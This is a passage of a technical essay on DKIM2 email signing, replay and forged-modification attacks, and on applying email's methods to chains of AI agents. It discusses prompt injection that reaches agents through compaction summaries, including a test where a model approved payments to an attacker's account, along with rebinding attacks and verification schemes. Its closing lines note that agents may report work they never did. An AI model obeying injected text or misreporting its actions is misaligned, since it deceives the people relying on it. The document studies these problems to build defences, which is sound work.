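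For these cases the draft provides the null recipe, written `{"b":null}`, which marks the previous version of the body as impossible to rebuild. Suppose a filter at `filter.example` handles Alice's message just before Bob's server and uses a null recipe. Bob's server can still verify all the signatures and restore the earlier header fields. It has the hash of the body the bank signed, but no copy of that body to check against it. It must trust that the filter's new text is a fair version of the old one, much as it had to trust the alumni office under ARC.

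The message is therefore not fully verified, and the draft classes the result as a permanent error, but the receiver may still accept it. Clayton and colleagues expect operators to use null recipes only when they have a contract with the next recipient. If Bob's employer pays for the filter, for example, the employer knows which company changed the text and why.

That contract probably doesn't cover anyone else. If Bob forwards his work mail to a private account, the private provider receives a message irreversibly changed by a company it has no dealings with. The draft forbids the employer's server to send such a message onwards without an arrangement, and no later server can repair it. The employer could delete all the DKIM2 fields and start a new chain as the originator, but the From address would then have to match its own domain, so Alice's address would disappear from that field, as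 it does on mailing lists now.

The null recipe applies to the whole body, so a filter that uses it when removing one attachment can no longer prove that the remaining lines are original. The recipe format cannot express "lines 1 to 3 are original, and the rest is gone". The null recipe also cannot be used for headers, where all changes have had to be reversible since version 03. A filter that removes a card number from the subject line therefore has to repeat the number in the recipe.

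Herr wants operators of such filters to use null recipes by default, and receivers to treat them as normal when they come from a known, legitimate service. Otherwise, operators that protect private data would have their mail delivered less reliably. The advice is reasonable, but it depends on the receiver knowing the service, because anyone can declare a null recipe, including a forger who has replaced Alice's whole message.

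### Signed addresses expose replay

An ordinary DKIM signature does not cover the envelope, which makes replay possible. A spammer opens an account with a reputable provider and sends himself one message, which the provider signs. He then resends the signed copy to a million people, and the spam benefits from the provider's reputation. Any limit the provider sets on how many messages each customer can send does not prevent this, because the provider sent only one.

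Suppose the spammer uses an account at `mail.example` to write to `me@crook.example`. The provider's DKIM2 signature records that address as the recipient. If he resends the message unchanged to Carol, the check on her server fails because RCPT TO doesn't match the signed recipient. He can still add a second signature, as `crook.example`, with Carol's address in `rt`. The chain is then valid because he did receive the message at that domain, but it identifies `crook.example` as the intermediary that sent the message to Carol. He could not have extended the chain if he had sent the first copy to a domain whose private key he doesn't have.

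An intermediary that sends copies of a message to more than one address must set the "exploded" flag, as the club did. A large provider can use the hashes of version 1 to recognise copies of the same original, and so watch for messages that reach many mailboxes through an intermediary without the flag. If the spammer sets the flag, he is declaring that `crook.example` is something like a mailing list, and the provider can consider whether that is plausible. Signatures have a 14-day limit, so the provider doesn't have to keep records of old messages indefinitely.

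Counting copies does not help a small server that receives only one. It can also mislead when several people independently forward the same newsletter to one provider, though Clayton and colleagues expect replay attacks to involve so many more copies that the difference will be obvious. As under ARC, a spammer can keep registering new domains, but a receiver can be wary of a domain that has no history and suddenly starts distributing somebody else's mail.

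The addresses reduce privacy because any later system can read `bob@mail.example` in the alumni server's signature. Herr suggests that forwarding services deliver to a separate alias for each subscriber if they want to keep the real address private.

### Failure notices return along the same route

The signed addresses also stop failure notices from going to strangers. Today a spammer can put Alice's address in MAIL FROM, and a server that accepts the message but then can't deliver it may send the notice to her. Engineers call this backscatter. To avoid it, many servers finish examining a message while the sender is still connected, so they can refuse it before accepting it. DKIM2 requires MAIL FROM to match the latest signer, so a notice can go only to a system that took part in sending the message.

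Bob's server can therefore run a quick check of the newest signature, hashes and envelope addresses, accept the message and examine it properly afterwards. If it then decides against delivery, the notice travels back one hop at a time:

1. Bob's server sends a signed notice, with the message attached, to the alumni server's MAIL FROM address. Its signing domain must match the recipient named in the alumni server's signature, so an outsider cannot forge the notice.
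2. The alumni server checks that the attached header is the one it sent. It may deal with the failure itself or pass the notice on.
3. To pass it on, the server removes its own line from the message, deletes the DKIM2 fields it added and takes out every mention of `bob@mail.example`.
4. It sends a new notice to `bounces@club.example`, which reports that delivery to `bob@alumni.example` failed.

The club learns nothing about Bob's private address, and it can correct its subscriber list without sending Alice a useless notice about someone else's mailbox. For this to work, each forwarder must undo its own edits. A forwarder that used a null recipe must return the header without the body.

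Gondwana and colleagues hope that receivers will use the extra time. A provider could even remove a message from a mailbox after learning that it was malicious, and still tell the sender that delivery had failed.

### A forger can edit a genuine message

On the IETF's DKIM mailing list in April 2025, Larry M. Smith described an attack in which he would subscribe to a company's newsletter, alter an issue and resend it with valid DKIM2 fields. Clayton agreed that this was possible, but would not call it replay if the attacker sent only single copies. Smith, who called it "malicious modification", accepted that an investigator could discover what had happened, but was concerned about what the reader's mail program would show.

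Emanuel Schorsch gave a more concrete example of the danger a year later. Someone who has received a real message from `noreply@irs.gov`, an address at the US tax authority, could change its links and send it on. If filters caught the first attempt, the attacker could keep adjusting the message until one got through. Allowing only plain text would not prevent this, because the attacker could add a request to call a phone number to make a payment.

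The attack follows the draft's rules. Suppose a crook at `crook.example` receives a notice from Alice's bank, adds a telephone number, writes a recipe that correctly undoes the change, and signs the altered message. The From address still names the bank, the bank's signature verifies on the rebuilt original, and the message passes DKIM2. Today the altered message would fail DMARC, and the bank's `reject` policy would apply. A receiver that treated every DKIM2 pass as a DMARC pass would lose that protection.

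One participant had suggested defining a set of safe changes, such as a short subject tag in square brackets or a few lines of plain text under a row of dashes. Murray Kucherawy, a co-author of the DKIM standard, replied that he could abuse each of the examples. He asked how a program could decide whether a change was evil, and preferred to think of the choice as reducing risk. One reason for scepticism is that the request to call a number would fit in a short footer.

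Schorsch would use the recorded changes as evidence for spam filters, which already weigh many signals. For most mail with an altered body, he would treat the signature as failed and show the intermediary's address as the sender. He would consider exceptions for trusted mailing lists or very small additions to the subject. This policy is safer but helps an unfamiliar club less, because its subscribers would still not see Alice as the sender.

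Receivers would then need allow lists again, as they did for ARC, but they would have much better information. Bob's server can examine the two lines the club added separately from Alice's three. If the club has added the same footer to every message for a year, a new telephone number in it is easy to notice.

Even so, Bob's server cannot tell from the recipe whether the number is fraudulent. The two flags that version 07 removed might have helped. If the bank could still mark its notices as not to be modified, a receiver would have a simple reason to distrust any altered copy.

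### Custody without recipes

DKIM2 requires more work from mail operators than ARC did. Every forwarder has to sign, even if it changes nothing, and every mailing list has to work out recipes for its edits. *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026) proposes a lighter version that operators could add through a milter, a filter that plugs into existing mail software, without changing the software itself. The profile requires signed envelope addresses, the chain of custody and authenticated failure notices, but makes body recipes optional. It is Moccia's own proposal, and the IETF working group has not adopted it.

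Levine objected that experienced milter authors saw no difficulty in implementing all of DKIM2. He also thought that a chain of custody without recipes would repeat ARC, which "we know from extensive experience" does not solve the mailing-list problem. Moccia answered that ARC's main weakness was that it did not sign the envelope addresses, which the lighter version would do.

Signed addresses stop the simplest replays, but Bob's server can't use them to check whether the club changed "3 pm" to "4 pm". It would have to trust the club about that, so Levine is right about mailing lists. Moccia's profile could still suit a forwarder that never edits anything, because such a forwarder has no changes to record.

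Moccia also argued that recipes add little security because "bad guys lie about recipes too". Several dishonest servers in a row could agree on a false history. Gondwana asked for an example, and pointed out that a recipe must produce text that matches the hash in the previous signature. Nobody can do that with a false text without breaking the hash function. If one dishonest person runs both the club and the alumni office, he can make either appear responsible for changing the time, but he can't make it appear that the bank wrote "4 pm" because he can't sign as the bank.

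The limit on lying protects the honest domains in a chain, but Herr warns that colluding systems can still construct a consistent but misleading history. A receiver therefore has to decide how far to trust each domain that changed the text, and if the originator is dishonest too, the whole history may be made up.

Moccia's privacy objection is stronger. Recipes create new copies of deleted material and send them to every later recipient and archive, which he thinks may conflict with European data protection law. Levine found this implausible, since the recipient was going to get the message anyway, and told anyone worried about it to consult a lawyer. Levine's reasoning works for a footer, but not for a card number that an intermediary removed on purpose. By September, Herr's draft acknowledged the conflict and recommended null recipes for such cases, although an operator who uses them gives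 up full verification.

The move to DKIM2 will also be gradual. Herr advises senders to sign with both DKIM and DKIM2, and receivers to check both, until almost everyone has adopted DKIM2. Meanwhile, a receiver often can't tell whether a DKIM2 signature is missing because a forwarder hasn't adopted DKIM2 or because an attacker deleted the DKIM2 fields to get weaker checks.

### No limit on versions or recipes

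ARC allows at most 50 sets, but DKIM2 does not limit the number of versions or signatures, or the complexity of recipes. Clayton and colleagues reason that malicious senders would ignore a limit. A receiver may decide for itself what counts as "unacceptably complex" and refuse a message on that basis.

The recipe format does prevent one kind of attack. Copy steps must move forward through the text without overlapping, so a few instructions cannot repeat a line a million times. A rebuilt version can be no longer than the current text plus the literal text in the recipe. The attacker can still make the server do the work many times:

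```
work  ≈  number of versions  ×  size of the message
      =  1,000  ×  10 megabytes  =  10 gigabytes
```

A thousand short Message-Instance fields would add only a few hundred kilobytes to a ten-megabyte message, and one signature could cover them all. But Bob's server would have to rebuild and hash about ten gigabytes of text to verify the message. The quick check on arrival would not reveal the problem, because it covers only the newest version.

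Herr recommends that each operator set a ceiling on the number of fields, based on the longest routes in its normal mail, and reject messages that exceed it. He gives no figure, since a large company's internal route may be longer than a typical one across the internet. The ceiling protects the server, but an honest sender can't know in advance how many fields a distant receiver will accept.

A recipe grows with the amount of text that an intermediary removes. Ordinary mailing lists should stay far below any sensible size limit, since undoing a tag and a footer takes only a few dozen characters of instructions. If an intermediary replaces the entire body, the recipe has to contain the old one, and the message carries both versions to every later hop.

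## Which of these methods work when an agent rewrites what it receives

A mailing list adds a few lines to a message and leaves the rest alone, so a short recipe can undo the change. The agents in the purchasing example reduce a whole price list to one sentence. The case for applying email's experience to them rests on this argument:

1. The hops belong to parties who may not know one another.
2. These parties have legitimate reasons to change what they pass on.
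3. A signature binds exact bytes, so a change breaks the earlier signatures on the text.
4. The last party must therefore undo the change, trust someone's word about it, or get the source.

Mail engineers have tried all three approaches. DKIM2 lets recipients undo an intermediary's changes, ARC requires them to trust the intermediary's report of earlier authentication results, and some mailing lists attach the original message. Each step of the argument needs some qualification when applied to agents.

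### Chains inside one organisation

Many agents never deal with a stranger's agent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers and found that, of 67 systems in use or on trial, 52% mainly served the organisation's own employees, 40% served outside customers and about 8% served other software. These figures are only indirect evidence about chains of agents, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed estimates.

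A company that runs every hop can log what each agent received and look up the original. Adams and Levine report that ARC also worked best inside single organisations. If most agent chains stay in-house, their operators may not need much of what mail engineers built for messages between unrelated organisations.

But a company can be wrong about which of its chains are in-house. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that an apparently internal system gains an outside agent as soon as a customer or supplier uses one to interact with it. Some companies also deliberately delegate work to outside agents. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another, describes a typical deployment in which separate organisations run the agents for billing,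 compliance review and document generation.

Even a single agent can lose track of who wrote what. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, although a summary can also contain text from documents and attackers.

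The first premise can therefore be weaker and require only that the source and the last party are strangers. This is true of the supplier and the purchasing agent even if one company runs all the agents in between.

### Five kinds of hop

Agents have reasons to change what they receive, since that is often their job. But the second premise is too coarse, because "change" covers several operations that need different treatment.

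| Kind of hop | Example | Email method that fits | What the receiver must still judge or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on unchanged | a tool fetches the price list and returns it | an ordinary signature, as in DKIM | whether the supplier is honest |
| Reversible editing | an agent adds a note below the list | a DKIM2 recipe | whether the note is harmless |
| Condensing | an agent reduces the list to one sentence | a null recipe, or a recipe that contains the whole source | whether the sentence is faithful to the list |
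| Merging | an agent compares three suppliers | none as it stands | whether the agent used the right sources, and used them fairly |
| Acting | an agent places an order | signed recipient addresses, for part of the problem | whether the order was the right thing to do |

Email's methods apply almost directly to the cases in the first two rows. If a tool returns the supplier's file untouched, the supplier's signature stays valid, however many hops follow. An agent that adds a note can declare the addition, as the club declared its footer.

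The recipe format would need changes even for simple edits. An agent that sorts the price list by price loses no information, but DKIM2's copy steps must move forward through the text, so the recipe would have to spell out most of the lines again. A format for agents could allow copying in any order, but it would lose the protection against oversized output that DKIM2 gets from its forward-only rule.

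### Condensing and the null recipe

Suppose the second firm's agent condenses the supplier's list directly to "1,240 euros a unit". That drops the minimum order of 50 units and everything else in the list, so a recipe has almost nothing to copy.

In DKIM2 the natural choice would be a null recipe. The purchasing agent would have the hash of the supplier's list, the supplier's signature and the name of the firm that condensed the list, but not the list itself. It would have to trust that firm, just as Bob's server would have to trust a mail filter that had replaced the whole body.

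That may be acceptable if the purchasing company has hired the second firm and knows how its agent works. Clayton and colleagues had such contracts in mind when they allowed null recipes in email. In a long agent chain, the purchasing company may have a contract only with its immediate neighbour, and the agent that dropped the minimum could be two or three hops further back.

There is an exception. A recipe may consist entirely of literal text, so the second firm can put the whole price list into it:

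```
condensed version:   1,240 euros a unit

recipe:   {"b":[{"d":["Price list, June 2026",
                      ...
                      "Unit price: 1,240 euros",
                      "Minimum order: 50 units",
                      ... ]}]}
```

The purchasing agent follows the recipe, recovers the supplier's exact text and checks the supplier's signature on it. This formally undoes the change, though in practice the second firm has just attached the original.

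### The cost of carrying the source

DKIM2 encodes each recipe in base64, which represents every three bytes of data with four characters. If the price list is 120 kB long, the recipe is about a third longer:

```
source            120,000 bytes
recipe            120,000 × 4/3  =  160,000 bytes
condensed text         18 bytes
```

This leaves out quotation marks and commas, which add little. Lines that aren't valid UTF-8 take up more space because DKIM2 encodes them twice. If the whole list were in an older encoding, it would take up about 213 kB.

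A 160 kB recipe would exceed the header limits that Moccia reports for two mail servers. Postfix by default limits a header field to 102,400 bytes, and Sendmail limits the whole header to 32,768. Even if nothing else took up space, the largest source that would fit is about 77 kB for Postfix and 25 kB for Sendmail. A server along the way may also cut off an oversized field without warning, which breaks verification for everyone after it.

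Agent chains don't have these limits. Mail engineers considered sending recipes as attachments to avoid the header limits, but people would then see unreadable code attached to ordinary emails. That wouldn't matter in data passed between programs. If the format also accepts plain text, the source takes up 120 kB instead of 160 kB.

The size matters more when a chain has many sources. An agent that compares 20 such lists would pass on 2.4 MB, or 3.2 MB in base64. Every later agent would have to store and forward that data, and any agent that used the sources would have to read them, which is the work that condensing was supposed to save.

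Some sources also can't be shared. A firm may have no right to pass on a market report it bought, or it may have removed personal data that the next company must not see. Herr's advice to use null recipes for removed material makes sense for agents too.

For a public price list, another method takes much less work. The second firm can pass on the list's address and its 32-byte hash, and the purchasing agent can fetch the list from that address and check it against the hash. If the supplier has changed the list since the hash was computed, the hashes won't match, but a buyer would want to know about the new terms anyway.

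### Having the source does not make the summary faithful

The purchasing agent can now read the supplier's terms. It still has no proof that the condensed version represents them fairly, because the recipe contains no copy steps and so produces the same price list whatever the second firm wrote. All of these versions pass:

| Condensed version | Rebuilt list matches its hash | Supplier's signature | Second firm's signature | Faithful |
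|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,240 euros a unit, minimum order 50" | yes | valid | valid | yes |
| "1,240 euros a unit" | yes | valid | valid | no, it omits the minimum |
| "990 euros a unit" | yes | valid | valid | no, the price is wrong |

Undoing the club's edit to Alice's message also showed which lines of the edited message were hers, but a summary in new words has no original part to identify.

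An agent can make a summary easier to check by quoting its source. Fei and colleagues note that text copied verbatim can keep its proof of origin through a summary, while newly written text has no such proof. The purchasing agent could then confirm that the line "Unit price: 1,240 euros" appears in the signed list, but the minimum order would still be missing from the summary. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand over requirements, calls verbatim provenance "necessary but not sufficient".

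To check that a rewrite is faithful, a person or a second model has to compare its meaning with the source's, and either can make a mistake. If the comparison happens earlier in the chain, the receiver gets a signed judgement that it has to trust, much as it has to trust a sealer's results under ARC. Carrying the source still helps, because it lets the receiver make the comparison itself or choose who makes it.

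A receiver that has only the summary can't do even that. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any program that decides from the text alone. Suppose a program reads a text and decides whether to allow a payment to an account named in it. Either a legitimate source or an attacker wrote the record containing the account number. Then:

```
P(allow | legitimate record) − P(allow | forged record)  ≤  TV
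```

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could use the text to tell the two situations apart. It is 1 if texts with legitimate records never look like texts with forged ones, and 0 if they look exactly alike. An attacker who copies the usual format and chooses a plausible account number can bring TV close to 0. The program will then allow forged records about as often as legitimate ones, even if it uses a better model.

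In one test, a user asked an agent to pay the rent to a named payee, but an attacker's notice listed a different account to pay. One model allowed payments to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when it derived the agent's permissions from a summary, and in none when it derived them from the user's own words.

### Signing the price and the minimum separately

The third premise is true of any signature, but the signer can choose which bytes to sign. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a scheme for relays that sit between an agent and the company whose model it uses. The signature covers the parts of an answer that trigger actions, in a standard form, so a relay can reformat the answer harmlessly but can't change what the agent will do. The supplier could likewise sign each of its terms:

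```
unit price:      1,240 euros     signature A
minimum order:   50 units        signature B
```

The price can now pass through any number of summaries and arrive with a valid signature. However, the second firm's agent can pass on the first line and drop the second, and signature A still verifies. Separate signatures protect each line's content but make it easier to lose a condition. When the supplier signed only the whole file, dropping a line broke the signature.

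The supplier can prevent this by signing the price and the minimum as one record, or by signing the number of terms that belong together. Fei and colleagues include a similar count in their design for user messages. Without the count, an attacker could leave out the latest message, such as a cancellation, and the remaining messages would still pass verification.

Exchanging named fields instead of free text also helps. Reid and colleagues recommend this because a sender may omit something important and the receiver may guess instead of asking. If every quotation must have a field for the minimum order, an empty field is easy to notice. But whoever designs the form has to foresee which conditions matter, and a supplier can always add a footnote that fits none of the fields.

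It also matters who signs each claim. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages between agents, marks some claims as proven, but notes that an agent signing its own results with its own key can mark them however it likes. If the supplier signs "minimum order: 50 units", the signature is good evidence of the supplier's terms, whereas the second firm's signature on the same line is evidence only of what its own agent wrote.

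A more radical idea is to hash the meaning of a text instead of its wording. Software can convert texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. But *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that "a hash has no tolerance", so two lists that differ in a single bit produce unrelated hashes. A receiver could compare the numbers directly and accept a near match, but it would have to decide how much difference to allow. "1,240 euros a unit" might well count as a near match for the same sentence with a minimum order added.

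### Merging several sources

DKIM2 gives each version of a message one predecessor. That suits email, where a message normally starts with one author. Suppose instead that the second firm's agent has lists from three suppliers:

| Supplier | Unit price | Minimum order | Cost of getting at least 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,240 euros | 50 | 62,000 euros |
| B | 1,310 euros | none | 26,200 euros |
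| C | 1,450 euros | none | 29,000 euros |

The agent reports that supplier A is cheapest, which is true per unit but not for a buyer who needs 20. No recipe can recover "the previous version" from the report, because there were three previous versions.

The record has to branch, with one signed reference for each input. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes something similar for web pages written for agents. Each page lists the pages it draws on, and each of those has its own certificate, so a reader can follow the references back to the primary sources. In the purchasing example, the buyer's agent could check three suppliers' signatures and read the terms.

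The references still don't show how the agent combined its inputs. The claim "A is cheapest" depends on all the lists but appears in none of them. It also depends on suppliers the agent never looked at, and a record of inputs can't show whether one of them was cheaper. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' work, distinguishes inputs that support an agent's conclusion from those that only influence it. A list of everything the agent read doesn't show which inputs support the conclusion.

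Merging is even riskier when an input grants permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an approval to send a report to one recipient. If an agent blends that approval with factual notes, the next agent may be unable to tell who approved what, or that the approval covered only that recipient. The paper suggests linking each claim to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence. It leaves open how to keep those links intact when an agent combines or rewrites the claims.

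The same caution applies to tools that return other people's text. If a search tool signs its results, the signature shows only that the tool returned them. The documents inside may come from anyone, so Fei and colleagues insist that a receiver decide separately whether to trust each field.

### Logs can show what happened

An agent's software can record every document the agent read and every step it took. The purchasing company could inspect this log and repeat the work, so it wouldn't need to undo the summary or accept the second firm's word. This seems to get around the fourth step of the argument.

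The log could show that the second firm's agent received the line about the minimum order and left it out, which would settle who was responsible. But to judge the omission, the purchasing company has to see the price list in the log, so it still needs the source. Rerunning the model doesn't prove much either, because it may produce a different summary the second time, and an identical summary may contain the same mistake.

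The second firm also keeps the log, so someone has to vouch for the log. Wang and colleagues found that researchers seldom report protecting such records against tampering. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the operator's software, not the agent, sign a hash of each output. An investigator could then prove which operator released the exact text, but not that the text was harmless.

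Special hardware can go further and certify which program is running. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, describes combining certificates from several hops as an open problem. If one agent has checked a second, and the second has checked a third, it isn't clear when a user can rely on the third. Even a complete set of certificates wouldn't show that a summary is faithful, since a certified program can write a bad one.

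### Binding a result to one recipient and task

When the purchasing agent places its order, it produces an effect in the world. The supplier can cancel an order, but no recipe can reverse it. The useful checks come before the action, and they don't have to involve the summary at all. A short program with access to the signed terms can compare them with the order:

```
quantity ordered:   20
minimum order:      50
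20 ≥ 50             false, so do not send
```

This catches the mistake whether or not anyone noticed it in the condensed version. It works because the minimum is a number and the rule is simple. The program also needs terms that really come from the supplier. *Signed but Not Safe* reports that without a signature, such a program will enforce a forged requirement just as it would a genuine one.

Some actions depend on a change that a third party can confirm. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes an approved payment to "merchant 9". Another component replaces that name with a bank account number, and if it is faulty or compromised, it may insert an attacker's account. The component's signature will still be valid, so signing again at every hop doesn't help. *CONTINUITY* instead requires a trusted directory to sign a statement that the account belongs to merchant 9. The receiver then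 has to trust the directory instead of the component that made the change.

Signed results also need protection against replay, as email does. Suppose the supplier waives the minimum order for one customer's trial order and signs "minimum order waived". Another buyer's agent could present a copy. The original customer's agent could also use it again next month, and the recipient's name would not reveal this because the recipient is the same. The signature should therefore cover more than DKIM2's addresses do:

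```
statement:    minimum order waived
recipient:    buyer.example
task:         trial order 4711
valid until:  30 June 2026
uses:         1
```

Zheng and Yang call this kind of misuse "rebinding" and also use the term for approvals that someone moves to a different destination or action. The supplier has to keep a list of the waivers it has already honoured, since a signature alone can't show whether someone has used a waiver before.

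A signed receipt can help settle disputes after an agent has acted. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party that receives the agent's action issue the receipt. In a purchase, the supplier would confirm the order it received, so the buyer wouldn't depend on its own agent's account of what the agent sent.

### Keeping the author and the last handler apart

Rewriting the From address let list mail pass DMARC, but the pass no longer proved anything about Alice. Designers of agent chains could easily repeat this. If the second firm discarded the supplier's signature and signed the condensed version as its own, the purchasing agent would see a valid signature from a known company and could miss that it had no evidence about the supplier.

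Compaction in Claude Code and Codex makes the opposite mistake by attributing a model's words to the user. A program that checks the agent's actions against the user's wishes may then take its instructions from a summary. Fei and colleagues propose that the agent keep reading the summary while the checking program receives only the user's own messages, complete and unaltered. If any message is missing or altered, the agent loses permission to act.

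Both mistakes happen because the record uses one field for two facts. The record of the condensed price list should name the supplier as the author of the terms and the second firm as the author of the summary, and include each company's signature on the text it wrote.

### Is email a poor guide?

The best reason for thinking so is that a person usually reads the email in the end. Bob may notice that a message doesn't sound like Alice, and he can phone her. If the authentication result is unclear, his server can put the message in the spam folder with little harm. A purchasing agent, however, may commit 24,800 euros before anyone has read the text it relied on. That text may also contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, which email authentication was not designed to stop.

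Agents also have options that mail servers lack. For example, the purchasing agent can ask the supplier whether there is a minimum order. Companies are still building these chains, so they can agree on forms and limits now without accommodating forty years of existing software. A designer might reasonably conclude that spending limits, confirmations and direct questions deserve more attention than signed histories.

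These points are strong, but email software also acts without human review. Mailing-list programs removed subscribers who had done nothing wrong in 2014, and Zoho's server accepted a forged ARC chain. An agent that makes Zoho's error can spend money immediately, so distinguishing a valid signature from a true statement matters more for an agent than for a mail server.

The argument also applies to direct questions. The purchasing agent can ask the supplier and get the source, or ask the second firm and get that firm's word. These choices follow from how signatures work and don't depend on email.

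Human review can replace the missing reader for some decisions. Pan and colleagues found that people often made the final check on agents' output, and a company can have someone look at a 24,800-euro order. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce decisions faster than people can examine them. A company whose agents place thousands of small orders a day would need to have people review only the unusual ones and let a program compare the rest with the suppliers' signed terms.

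## Proposals for signing the changes agents make

The second firm's signature on "1,240 euros a unit" doesn't show the purchasing agent which text the firm condensed, whether anyone had allowed the firm to change the terms, or whether the firm's agent ever consulted the supplier. Three designs from 2026 each use signed records to address one of these gaps. A fourth puts a trace into the wording itself, for text that has lost its records.

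### AEX signs what went in and what came out

When a program sends a request to a hosted language model, the request and the answer often pass through other companies' software, which may add instructions to the request, remove personal data from the answer or repackage it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an "attestation extension" under which trusted intermediaries sign a receipt for each change they make.

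Suppose the purchasing agent asks about the supplier's terms through the second firm. The research firm's agent answers in full, and the second firm condenses the answer. Each firm signs a receipt:

```
research firm:   request  <hash R>
                 answer   <hash 1>
                 signature A

second firm:     request  <hash R>
                 before   <hash 1>
                 after    <hash 2>
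                 policy   condense/v1
                 signature B
```

The second firm also signs the whole set. The purchasing agent then makes four checks:

1. It hashes the request it sent and compares the result with hash R.
2. It hashes the answer it received and compares the result with hash 2.
3. It checks that each change starts from the hash at which the previous step ended.
4. It verifies the signatures and decides whether it trusts each signer.

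The purchasing agent never sees the full answer behind hash 1, so it has to trust the second firm that the short text fairly represents the long one. Bob's server had to trust the alumni office in the same way, which makes ARC the closest email method. Guan states that AEX does not prove a change to be "semantically correct, reasonable, or minimal". A firm that dropped the minimum order could still truthfully label the change "condense".

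AEX improves on ARC in one respect. A dishonest server could attach the club's ARC results from an old message to a new one. With AEX, the purchasing agent can include a fresh random number in the request hash, so receipts from an earlier conversation no longer match. The second firm can still misrepresent the current answer, but it has to sign a statement linking that answer to the false version.

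Hosted models often send an answer in pieces as they write it, so AEX also links the pieces:

```
chain 0  =  H(request hash, hash of the request as executed)
chain i  =  H(chain i−1, H(i, piece i))
```

The signer signs the last value, which changes if someone removes, adds or reorders a piece. If the connection breaks after "1,240 euros a unit" and before "minimum order 50", the final signature is missing, so the agent can tell that the answer is incomplete. A signer may also sign checkpoints, but only for an answer that nobody rewrites. Without checkpoints, the agent must wait for the end before it treats any part as verified, which matters if it would act on the first line.

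Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two relays and a simulated model provider on a single computer. All 100 timed runs verified, with median checking times between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds depending on the type of answer. These times are short, but the test didn't include a real model or a dishonest signer whose signature the verifier trusted. Guan acknowledges that AEX can't help if the signer is malicious. Each receiver also still needs its own list of signers to trust, which is the problem that limited ARC. AEX allows each version of an answer only one predecessor, so it can't describe a report that merges three price lists.

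### CONTINUITY checks whether someone allowed the change

In the payment to "merchant 9" that Zheng and Yang describe, a component could validly sign an attacker's account number. Its signature also doesn't show that it was allowed to change the account, or that the permission behind the payment is still valid.

Their answer is to set the rules in advance. The company running the system lists the steps an action will pass through. For each step, it specifies which component may perform it, which fields must stay the same, and which may change under which rule. Every component signs the action as it leaves and a receipt linking that version to the previous one. Before anything happens in the outside world, a verifier works through the chain:

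1. It checks that the request entered through an approved component and that a trusted authority granted permission for the task.
2. At each step, it checks that the signer is the one assigned to that step.
3. It compares the versions before and after, works out for itself which fields changed, and checks the receipt against the result.
4. For each changed field, it looks for a rule that allows the change and a signed statement from an independent party that the new value is right. For the merchant's account, that party is the trusted directory.
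5. It checks that no step has increased the permissions.
6. It issues a single-use permit for the exact action. The component that carries out the action checks again that the permission is current.

CONTINUITY resembles DKIM2 in that the verifier has both versions and can see any undeclared change. But DKIM2 accepts every declared change and leaves the receiver to judge it, while CONTINUITY has people decide beforehand which changes are acceptable. This avoids Kucherawy's question of how a program could recognise an evil change. Deciding beforehand works better for a payment, which has a few named fields, than for a paragraph of text.

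### A price from outside the company

A purchasing system cannot refuse all outside data, since it needs the supplier's price. CONTINUITY handles this with a "typed release", a signed permission for one outside value to fill one field. For the price list, it might contain:

```
source:        supplier's price list, <hash>
field:         unit_price
value:         1,240 euros, <hash>
allowed range: 1 to 1,500 euros
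action:        place order, through the purchasing tool
task:          buy 20 units
valid until:   1 June 2026, 12:00
```

A validator that the company trusts signs the release, which covers the exact value. An agent therefore can't reuse it for a price of 1,300 euros, even though that price is within the range. Zheng and Yang say that integrity is not semantic correctness, so if the validator misread the list, CONTINUITY will still enforce the wrong price.

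The release also does nothing about the missing minimum order. Zheng and Yang prove a simple result that explains why. If a decision depends on a field and an earlier step drops it, then some cases that need different decisions will look identical:

```
price 1,240 euros, minimum 50   →   "1,240 euros a unit"
price 1,240 euros, no minimum   →   "1,240 euros a unit"
```

An agent that has only the sentence must treat both cases alike. It can refuse to order, or it can get the missing field from a source it can authenticate. If the company had made the minimum order a required field, a step that dropped it would fail.

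### What CONTINUITY stopped in tests

Zheng and Yang devised 32 kinds of fault, such as a swapped destination or a reused permit. They set each fault in four types of work and generated 20 versions of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful action under the full system. All 700 ordinary tasks went through, and the system referred all 200 unclear tasks for further checks.

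The most effective partial system in the comparison let 65.6% of the attacks succeed. It checked the company's policy early and issued a permit for the exact final action, but didn't check what happened in between. If a component swapped in the attacker's account after the policy check, the permit named that account.

The researchers inserted the faults directly instead of running a language model, and they wrote both the faults and the defence, so these percentages don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The tests do show that two sensible controls can leave a large gap that neither covers. Checking a complete record took a median of 4.2 milliseconds. The record grew from about 8 kB for one step to 49 kB for 20 steps, because the prototype stores the whole action at every step.

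The prototype supports only one kind of permitted change, replacing a name with the address it stands for. A currency conversion would need its own rule and its own trusted party. The company must also route every order through the final check. If an agent can instead order through an ordinary web browser, the rest of the system offers no protection.

The company's own configuration gives the signers their authority. It lists the change each signer may make as well as the signer, so it is more precise than the allow lists mail providers used for ARC. An attacker who steals the key for one step gains only that step's powers, but a stolen key for granting permissions undermines everything that depends on it. Zheng and Yang note that separate organisations may need a shared way to find each other's trusted signers and withdraw trust from them, which the prototype doesn't provide.

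### Evidence the agent cannot write

An agent may also report work it never did, and its own signature wouldn't make the report true. It can claim to have checked the supplier's site because an attacker's text misled it, or because the model treated a failed fetch as successful.

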